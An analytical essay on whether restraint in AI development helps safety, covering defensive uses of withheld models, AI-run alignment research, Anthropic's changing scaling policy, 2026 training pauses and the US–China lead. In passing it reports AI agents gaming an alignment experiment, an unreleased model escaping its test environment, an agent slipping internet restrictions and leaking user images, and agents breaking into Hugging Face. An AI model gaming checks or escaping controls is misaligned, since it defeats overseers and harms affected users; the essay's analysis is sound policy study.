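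If historians write about the failures of restraint more often than the successes, restraint will seem less effective than it was. Suppose that countries or scientists held back twenty times, and rivals went ahead in five of those cases. If historians write about all five failures but only three of the successes, restraint will seem to have failed five times out of eight rather than five out of twenty. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. It is also often unclear whether people gave up a technology out of caution or because it was useless, and only cases of caution are evidence about restraint.

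Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction, because a rival that cheats undetected appears to have complied. For almost twenty years, the public evidence on biological weapons was mainly that the United States had renounced them and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning them. If Pasechnik had not defected in 1989, restraint might have looked successful for much longer.

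## Whether defences can be built without building the dangerous technology

When the United States gave up biological weapons, it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Deterrence is little use against an accident, an anonymous hacker or an AI system that has escaped control, so people need other defences against these dangers. Drexler, More and Amodei all expect the dangerous technology to help build those defences. Whether restraint would leave people unprotected depends on which defences can be built without that technology.

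### What a defence needs

Some defences need the dangerous technology itself, others need only knowledge of it, and many need neither. Computer security has examples of all three. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was keeping from the public because nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the scheme, models already on sale could find many software flaws but not the most sophisticated ones, which took a model like Mythos to find quickly and cheaply.

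Fixing a flaw doesn't require the model that found it, because a programmer can write the patch from a good bug report. Other precautions don't depend on knowing about any particular flaw. Requiring a second proof of identity, using strict default settings and keeping detailed logs make a network safer against many kinds of attackers.

In biology, too, some defences can be built without the dangerous technology, while others are harder to build without it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine without a sample of the virus, within days of Chinese scientists publishing its genetic sequence. But showing that the vaccine worked took trials among people at risk of catching the virus. Nobody can run such a trial for a pathogen that exists only in a weapons laboratory, so researchers may want to make some of it to test a vaccine on animals. Ventilation and masks help against any airborne germ,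 including one that nobody has identified.

A country or company that gives up a dangerous technology can still work on many defences. But general precautions tend to have gaps, and a clever attacker may choose a method that gets round them.

### A timing example

Suppose a defence takes nine months to build, and nobody can start until the technology exists. A careful leader could have the technology today, and a reckless rival will have it in six months. The defence then arrives three months after the rival's version, which leaves people exposed for three months. If the leader pauses for p months, the defence takes d months once the technology exists, and the leader is L months ahead, then

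exposure = p + d − L

or zero if that comes out negative.

| | Leader has the technology | Rival has it | Defence is ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Now | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| 4-month pause, nothing prepared | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 months |
| 4-month pause, defence time cut to 4 months | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months |
| The same, but the rival pauses too | Month 4 | Month 10 | Month 8 | None |

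A pause does harm if researchers waste it, but it can do good if their preparation saves more time later than the pause takes. This condition is demanding because each month of preparation without the technology has to replace more than a month of work with it. In the table, preparation during a four-month pause saves five months of later work.

That could happen if the pause frees people who would otherwise be making models more capable. In the company pause that Irving defends, those people move to product work and to alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). It could also happen if the defence needs neither the technology nor knowledge of it, since work on it can start today whatever the leader does.

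The example assumes that the technology is harmless while only the careful leader has it. If the leader might lose control of it, or a thief might copy it, the exposure begins as soon as the leader succeeds, so arriving early doesn't protect anybody. The exposure then lasts nine months if the leader doesn't pause or does nothing during the pause, and four months if the leader uses the pause well.

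### What Mythos found

By 22 May the Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model. The software was different and Mozilla may have looked harder the second time, but that probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference.

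Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious. The model therefore often overstated how serious a flaw was, but rarely reported one that didn't exist.

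Patching went much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some of the delay was normal, because the usual rule gives maintainers 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

This is good evidence that a dangerous model can help defenders, but much weaker evidence that they needed an even stronger one. By May they already knew about more flaws than they could fix, so extra months before attackers had a similar model would probably have helped them more than a better way to find flaws. Anthropic expected many companies to develop such models soon. AI can also speed up patching, but that didn't require Mythos. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws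 in three weeks. They were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Models like Mythos created part of the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. The flaws already existed, and skilled people can find some of them by hand, but such models make them far easier to find and exploit. If nobody had been about to build such a model, many of the flaws might have stayed unnoticed for years. Glasswing is therefore evidence for building first only if someone else would soon have built a similar model.

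### Whether safety research needs frontier models

The dispute over the timing example is mostly about whether researchers can do the preparatory work without the stronger system. AI safety researchers might need a frontier model either to study it directly or as a tool for studying something else. An experiment by Anthropic in April 2026 is relevant to both uses.

The experiment dealt with a problem that people may face later, which is how to supervise an AI system more capable than they are. Researchers imitate it by having a weak model teach a strong one. They then measure how much of the gap between the two the strong model makes up:

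gap recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

As an example with invented scores, suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of the answers right and the strong model could get 80 per cent if taught with correct answers. If the strong model gets 70 per cent after learning from the weak one, it has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

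Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares AI agents with human researchers on this problem. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They recovered 97 per cent after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

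The two models under study were small and free to download, so a company that had stopped training new models could have run the same experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 was much stronger, but it already existed. Researchers could keep using such tools during a pause in training, though they wouldn't get better ones.

The result has serious limits. Anthropic chose a problem with a single numerical measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematical tasks but only 47 per cent on coding. The agents also tried to cheat. One bypassed the teacher by having the strong model choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was usually right. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and used the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they might miss subtler cheating in a messier problem.

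The experiment's most relevant limit appeared when Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, their technical report, gives an improvement of half a point, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suspect that they applied the method badly and that the idea may be sound. Either way, they could discover the problem only by trying the method on a large model.

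In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the faults of a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions within 60 hours. The best one, which used just over 2,000 training examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version and a perfect safety score. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent.

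Both sides can use this result. A weaker model did the research, which suggests that a company can make a good deal of progress on safety with models it already has. But the stronger model had to exist, at least in unfinished form, before Sonnet could work on it. A company could stop there and keep the unfinished model locked away while it worked on the faults. Anthropic warns that its tests are only a proxy for how models behave in real use, and it didn't check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training.

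How much researchers need frontier models also depends on what they are trying to do. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes progress on making AI safe from the ability to judge how risky a given development is. Researchers probably need frontier models most for judging risk, because tests on a small model can miss abilities that appear only in a larger one. They can at least begin developing better training methods on small models.

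### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been wasted

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much, because they couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or cheating. He writes that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" by comparison.

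He is at least partly right. Researchers could not have observed 2023 models organising anything like the break-in at Hugging Face. But they did learn useful things from weak models. Wen and colleagues, for example, took their supervision problem and one of their starting methods from a 2023 paper.

Governments could also have used the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that even the policies now attracting support are at least a year behind the technology. He argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, because nobody knew what form those dangers would take. That is a fair objection to detailed rules, but a weaker one to hiring inspectors, learning to track chips or talking to China, none of which required a more dangerous model.

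An obvious reply to Amodei is that his argument can be repeated at every stage. The next model will nearly always teach researchers something the current one can't, which gives them a reason to build one more before stopping. Amodei comes close to this in the policy essay. He accepts that AI may soon need controls more like those on nuclear materials, but adds, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

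By September, however, he was calling for a slowdown, so he evidently thinks the argument stops holding at some point. His own description of current models suggests that it already has. If they are an almost endless gold mine, researchers can keep learning from them for a long time without a stronger model. Lifland expects that researchers will need many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even if AI helps with the research, whereas Amodei hopes that one or two would make a large difference.

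Calls to stop can also be repeated. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a sceptical blog post, points out that people now at Anthropic were worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that seems quaint today. A company that can pause for only six months would waste that time by stopping too early. If a month of safety research on 2026 models were as useful as five months on 2023 models (an invented ratio), the company should wait until 2026 to pause, provided it can recognise the dangerous stage before reaching it. That is hard when AI is speeding up its own development.

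Anthropic recently delayed a model to work on defences. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Better security doesn't require a stronger model, and it is far more useful if it is in place before there is a new model to steal. But the delay gives everyone else very little extra time to prepare. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

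### How defensive work spreads the danger

A company that builds a dangerous model for defence may also help its rivals build one. In the timing example, if the leader's work lets the rival finish in four months instead of six, exposure rises from three months to five. That would do as much harm as the leader sitting idle for two months.

Alexander's plan for the careful companies tries to limit this. As Vitalik Buterin describes it, they would build the dangerous model but release it only just before less careful rivals overtook them. Holding the model back makes it harder to copy. But if the companies announce that it exists, rivals learn that such a model is possible, much as the Soviets learned from the American test of 1952 that a far bigger bomb could work. The announcement may also frighten rivals into hurrying. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's lead encourages others to race, and that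 the lead isn't worth this if the company's safety standards are still far too low.

Some of the help to other developers is more direct. Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic supported two new tests of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. Defenders need such tests to anticipate what attackers' models will be able to do, but a developer could also use them to train a model to exploit flaws better. It is hard to tell how much any of this has sped up other companies, since several were already working on similar models.

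Defenders can share some of a model's benefits without sharing the model. Firefox users got Mozilla's fixes without having access to Mythos. But a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic therefore usually waits about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing the details, to give people time to install it.

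## What happens when one AI company holds back

Keeping Mythos from the public was one of several cases in 2026 in which an AI company held back while its rivals carried on. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a while, and Anthropic postponed its next one. For years before that, companies had used the objection that restraint leaves dangerous technology to reckless actors when deciding how much restraint to promise. The clearest example is Anthropic's scaling policy.

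### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone develop biological weapons, and set safeguards for each. If the safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next level, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception based on what rivals did. According to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, set a much less demanding condition, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent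 protections.

With version 3, in February 2026, Anthropic made the exception the default. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to begin with strong safeguards and lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if competitors do so too, or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would give much the same result if everyone knew what every company was doing, but when nobody is sure, only the old rule requires the stronger safeguards.

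Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't prove them dangerous either. Governments had been slow to act. One company might also be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Some of these reasons have little to do with reckless rivals, since ambiguous test results would trouble even a company with no competitors.

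Another problem Williams and Freund mention is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level. Such a declaration could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause.

Some of Anthropic's duties still don't depend on what rivals do. It will keep at least its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Every three to six months it will publish a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It will also publish a list of safety goals, though it doesn't treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic now lists strong protection against states stealing its models only as a recommendation for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow that recommendation alone.

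Under the new policy, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its published report must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. This is a useful check because the argument is much easier to make in a meeting than to defend in a published document.

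Mowshowitz and other critics complained that Anthropic had broken a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to keep its commitments. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

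Karnofsky is right about the text, but a promise to pause is only useful if people expect the company to keep it when pausing is expensive. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been hardest, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and they came to see the new version as more honest and value the risk reports. But they also think something was lost, because a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model won't get the same reaction.

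### When a leader must still delay

The current version of the policy, from July 2026, has three commitments that depend on competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
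| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment is based on the idea that a leader can use part of its lead for safety without letting anyone overtake it. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. It would have to delay for up to three months if it needed the time, and could then go ahead even if it still had no good argument that the model was safe.

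None of the three covers the situation that critics of restraint worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. In April 2026 it revised the policy to say that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic (2026) describes this revision as a clarification, and it doesn't oblige the company to do anything.

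The first commitment may already be close to applying. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because AI is doing the research. It reworded this test in April and again in July, when it clarified that a steady overall pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

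On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't cross the threshold.

The first commitment requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes such evidence hard to imagine. Companies also find it difficult to compare their models. OpenAI has suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure is hard to compare across labs. The commitment may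 therefore never stop Anthropic from doing anything.

### How standards can fall in turn

Other companies have similar exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer, saying that the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

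There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, but it works much better for misuse than for accidents. If one company's model will help anybody make a weapon, a terrorist can use that model, and strict controls on the others prevent very little. But an AI system that escapes from OpenAI does its own damage no matter how careless Google is, so each company's precautions against losing control remain worth having.

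Clauses like these can also weaken one another. Suppose three companies score 8, 7 and 4 on an invented scale of protection, and each may drop to one point above its least careful rival. The first two can drop to 5. If a newcomer then releases a comparable model with a score of 2, all three can drop to 3. Every company has followed its own rules, yet the least careful developer has set the standard for everyone. Anthropic says it wants to avoid this outcome by not pausing alone.

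OpenAI's conditions would slow this down. Before lowering its safeguards, it said it would confirm that the risks had really changed and that the move wouldn't meaningfully add to them. It also said it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google's wording doesn't require it to stay more protective, so two companies that adopted it could each wait for the other. Anthropic's promises to match better safeguards encourage stronger protection, but the stronger promise no longer applies if even one careless competitor has a highly capable model.

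Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The OpenAI and Google clauses are older than version 3, so they can't be examples of this. But they appeared within about six months of Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so OpenAI and Google may well have copied the exception too.

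### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

OpenAI's training pause is the nearest thing to a real test of the objection. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI later said that it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. These may have been two separate pauses, but if they were the same one, it lasted at least two weeks.

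The Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网, 2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says the September pause followed several safety incidents. In one, an AI agent found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. That is plausible, but OpenAI was offering the pause as proof that it takes safety seriously, so it had a reason to stress the harm. In mid-September Karpf described Anthropic as "beating OpenAI at its own game", though Anthropic might well have been ahead without the pause. OpenAI was also soon competing again. By early November it had launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model with a "critical" cybersecurity rating, according to the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026).

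Even if Anthropic did gain from OpenAI's pause, that would only partly support the objection. The objection is that a more reckless developer will benefit, and Anthropic considers itself the more careful of the two. The case also can't show what happens when a company stops without a scare, or stops long enough for a rival to overtake it permanently.

Anthropic gave up much less with Mythos, because it kept using the model itself. It revealed the model in April and was still restricting access in late May. By November it had released a successor, Mythos 5.2, but Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

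Rivals presumably won some customers who would have paid for Mythos. GPT-6 Cyber suggests that at least one of them was catching up in cybersecurity, as Anthropic had expected. But it is hard to tell whether announcing Mythos while withholding it sped rivals up or slowed them down overall. The case also doesn't show whether Anthropic would have withheld Mythos if a competitor had already been selling something as capable.

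The third case was involuntary. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns without defining them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The suspension lasted roughly three weeks. Foreign customers who needed a top model then had to switch to a competitor or use an older Claude model, so rivals probably gained some business. If so, the damage didn't last, since by September Karpf was describing Anthropic as winning the race.

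This is some evidence that a leading AI company can survive a few weeks of lost sales, but it is very weak evidence about a pause in development, because an order to cut off customers doesn't stop a company from training its next model. Rivals also learned nothing about Anthropic's intentions, since the company had no choice.

Anthropic's delay of its next model from November to January is more informative because, according to Amodei, the company wasn't responding to any incident or credible concern about one. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work from the teams that make models more capable. Yicai adds that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

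Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But if Lifland and his colleagues are right that the delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic probably loses little of its lead as well. The delay isn't over, so it is too early to say whether any rival will gain.

OpenAI responded within hours, mostly with a proposal. Its leaders suggested a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which the industry would raise as it grew more confident in its safety methods. They also wanted common standards so that more cautious companies wouldn't fall behind. iFeng notes that the plan had less detail than Amodei's and didn't mention government. In June, however, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the company saying that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left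 to any one lab". Both companies cite competition as a reason for common rules, but both have also paused or delayed training without such rules.

### Whether rivals copied the outside evaluators

Anthropic has often said that its example can raise standards elsewhere, and its scaling policy is reasonable evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and say the frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But publishing a framework takes fairly little effort, and companies can adopt one without slowing down.

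Embedded evaluators are a harder test, because a company has to let outsiders see much of what its employees see. Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

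Other companies moved in the same direction. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI and the four other companies that joined Anthropic in the White House Accord promised outside scrutiny, with a deadline of 31 December.

This is not full imitation, however. The Accord asks companies to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and an auditor who checks documents a few times a year learns far less than an evaluator with an employee's access. Nobody can judge how much access the other companies will give until the auditors start work. Anthropic may also deserve only part of the credit, because the Hugging Face break-in had given everyone a reason to want outside scrutiny, and the government might have asked for auditors without Amodei's essay.

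Amodei also relies on recruits to spread responsible practices to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that it may depend partly on rivals overestimating how much the practices matter to recruits, since candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise those practices. The practices would still spread, but they might not last once the other companies noticed their mistake.

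Early evidence suggests that outside evaluators can be useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, supports Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It had already told investors that this might be imminent, so the review may not have changed its mind. Still, METR had publicly questioned a judgement that determines whether the company's strictest duties apply. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose if it did.

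### The charge of self-interest

A careful company that believes holding back would leave AI to reckless developers keeps building, just as a greedy one would. Decisions where caution and profit conflict therefore reveal more about a company's motives.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated slowdown wasn't genuine, and that Amodei wants to go "full speed ahead". Karpf notes that the company was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market and two straight profitable quarters while Amodei warned of the dangers. He thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money unless regulation changes the incentives.

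Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to stay true to its mission. The delayed model and the restrictions on Mythos are some evidence for this, and Giansiracusa spoke before the delay. But investors may not have minded the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning Amodei announced it. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the price may have risen for other reasons, but it suggests that a short delay costs a company less than executives sometimes claim. If so, the delay is weaker proof of Anthropic's sincerity, but rivals could more easily follow its example.

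The company's record on regulation is similarly mixed. In the spring, Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone. By November, Amodei had proposed such a law, which would mostly leave states free to go further. But a month earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had written that a leaked draft bill from the company wasn't clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

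Anthropic's new waiting period is much shorter than the one it wants when rivals have to wait too. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as experimental. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

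A company that sincerely accepts the objection and one that wants to look careful without giving up much would both choose a short wait if they wait alone and a long one if every company has to wait. The two would be easier to tell apart if Congress passed no law and the evaluators' findings got worse, because only the sincere company would then have much reason to lengthen its own wait.

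## What happens when one country slows its AI development

If one American AI company slows down, its American competitors are the most likely to gain. If the whole United States slowed down, most of the gain would go to China, the only other country with well-funded laboratories near the frontier. Whether China would overtake the United States depends largely on how long the slowdown lasted compared with the American lead, which people measure in very different ways.

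### The lead in months

In the spring of 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, examined a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had seen, but CAISI judged it to be about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had rated the model higher in its own technical report.

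Then in July another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that people see). In a broader ranking, it beat the model that was Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 per cent less.

A week later, British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running any code the attacker chooses, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps,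 compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

So the same model was level with American models at one kind of programming and far behind at another, and any single figure for the lead is an average over very different tasks. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. A gap of three percentage points is three months if the best models gain one point a month, but a year if they gain a quarter of a point a month.

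Most recent estimates of America's AI lead over China that are given in months fall between three and nine. Britain's AI Security Institute put downloadable models four to seven months behind the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs lead by six to nine months. Parekh described a three-to-six-month lead that was stretching to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the upper limit. Public rankings may understate the lead because they leave out models that companies withhold, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

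These figures mostly measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are today. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers would need to reach the present American level, and it is the one that matters for a pause. The two gaps can differ a lot. If Chinese labs are eight months behind but work at half the American speed, they need sixteen months to reach that level. If they can copy what the Americans have already worked out, they may need fewer than eight.

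### The lead in chips

The American lead in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, run by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings.

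Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but even the top of that range would be only about 12 per cent. The site is projected to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

China could still make up the difference with many smaller sites, so national totals are a better guide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or roughly seven to one. Wang also puts the ratio at seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Counting chips by location misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the real ratio may be somewhat lower.

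Chinese factories are unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, Huawei would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

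### Whether China would slow down too

Chinese labs trail by only a few months, despite having so few chips. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, credits the talent of Chinese researchers, but says their labs also depend on American chips they aren't supposed to have and on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

The evidence that AI chips are smuggled into China is fairly strong. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Other Chinese companies use American chips without importing them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba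 and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres.

It is harder to tell how much distillation matters. Anthropic says Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, and Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic's models. But Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter restrictions on them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If the American models refused to answer questions about attacks, Moonshot would have had little to copy. Or Moonshot may just have put less work into hacking.

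In November the United States moved to restrict all of these sources at once. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign chips completely, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model were no bigger an advance than before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed. An eight-month gap behind an American lab that kept its pace would grow to fourteen months after a year.

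This is probably the most direct evidence of how much a Chinese lab depends on the United States, though it is second-hand. It concerns chips, however, and an American pause in AI research wouldn't stop Nvidia from making them. If American labs bought fewer, there might even be more for others to buy. People who expect an American slowdown to slow China are relying on the other kinds of dependence, on published methods and on American models' answers.

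If American labs stopped, their existing models would still be there to copy, and Chinese labs could keep learning from them until they had caught up. After that, they would have to make advances on their own. So a pause might not delay China's catching up by much, but it could slow its progress afterwards.

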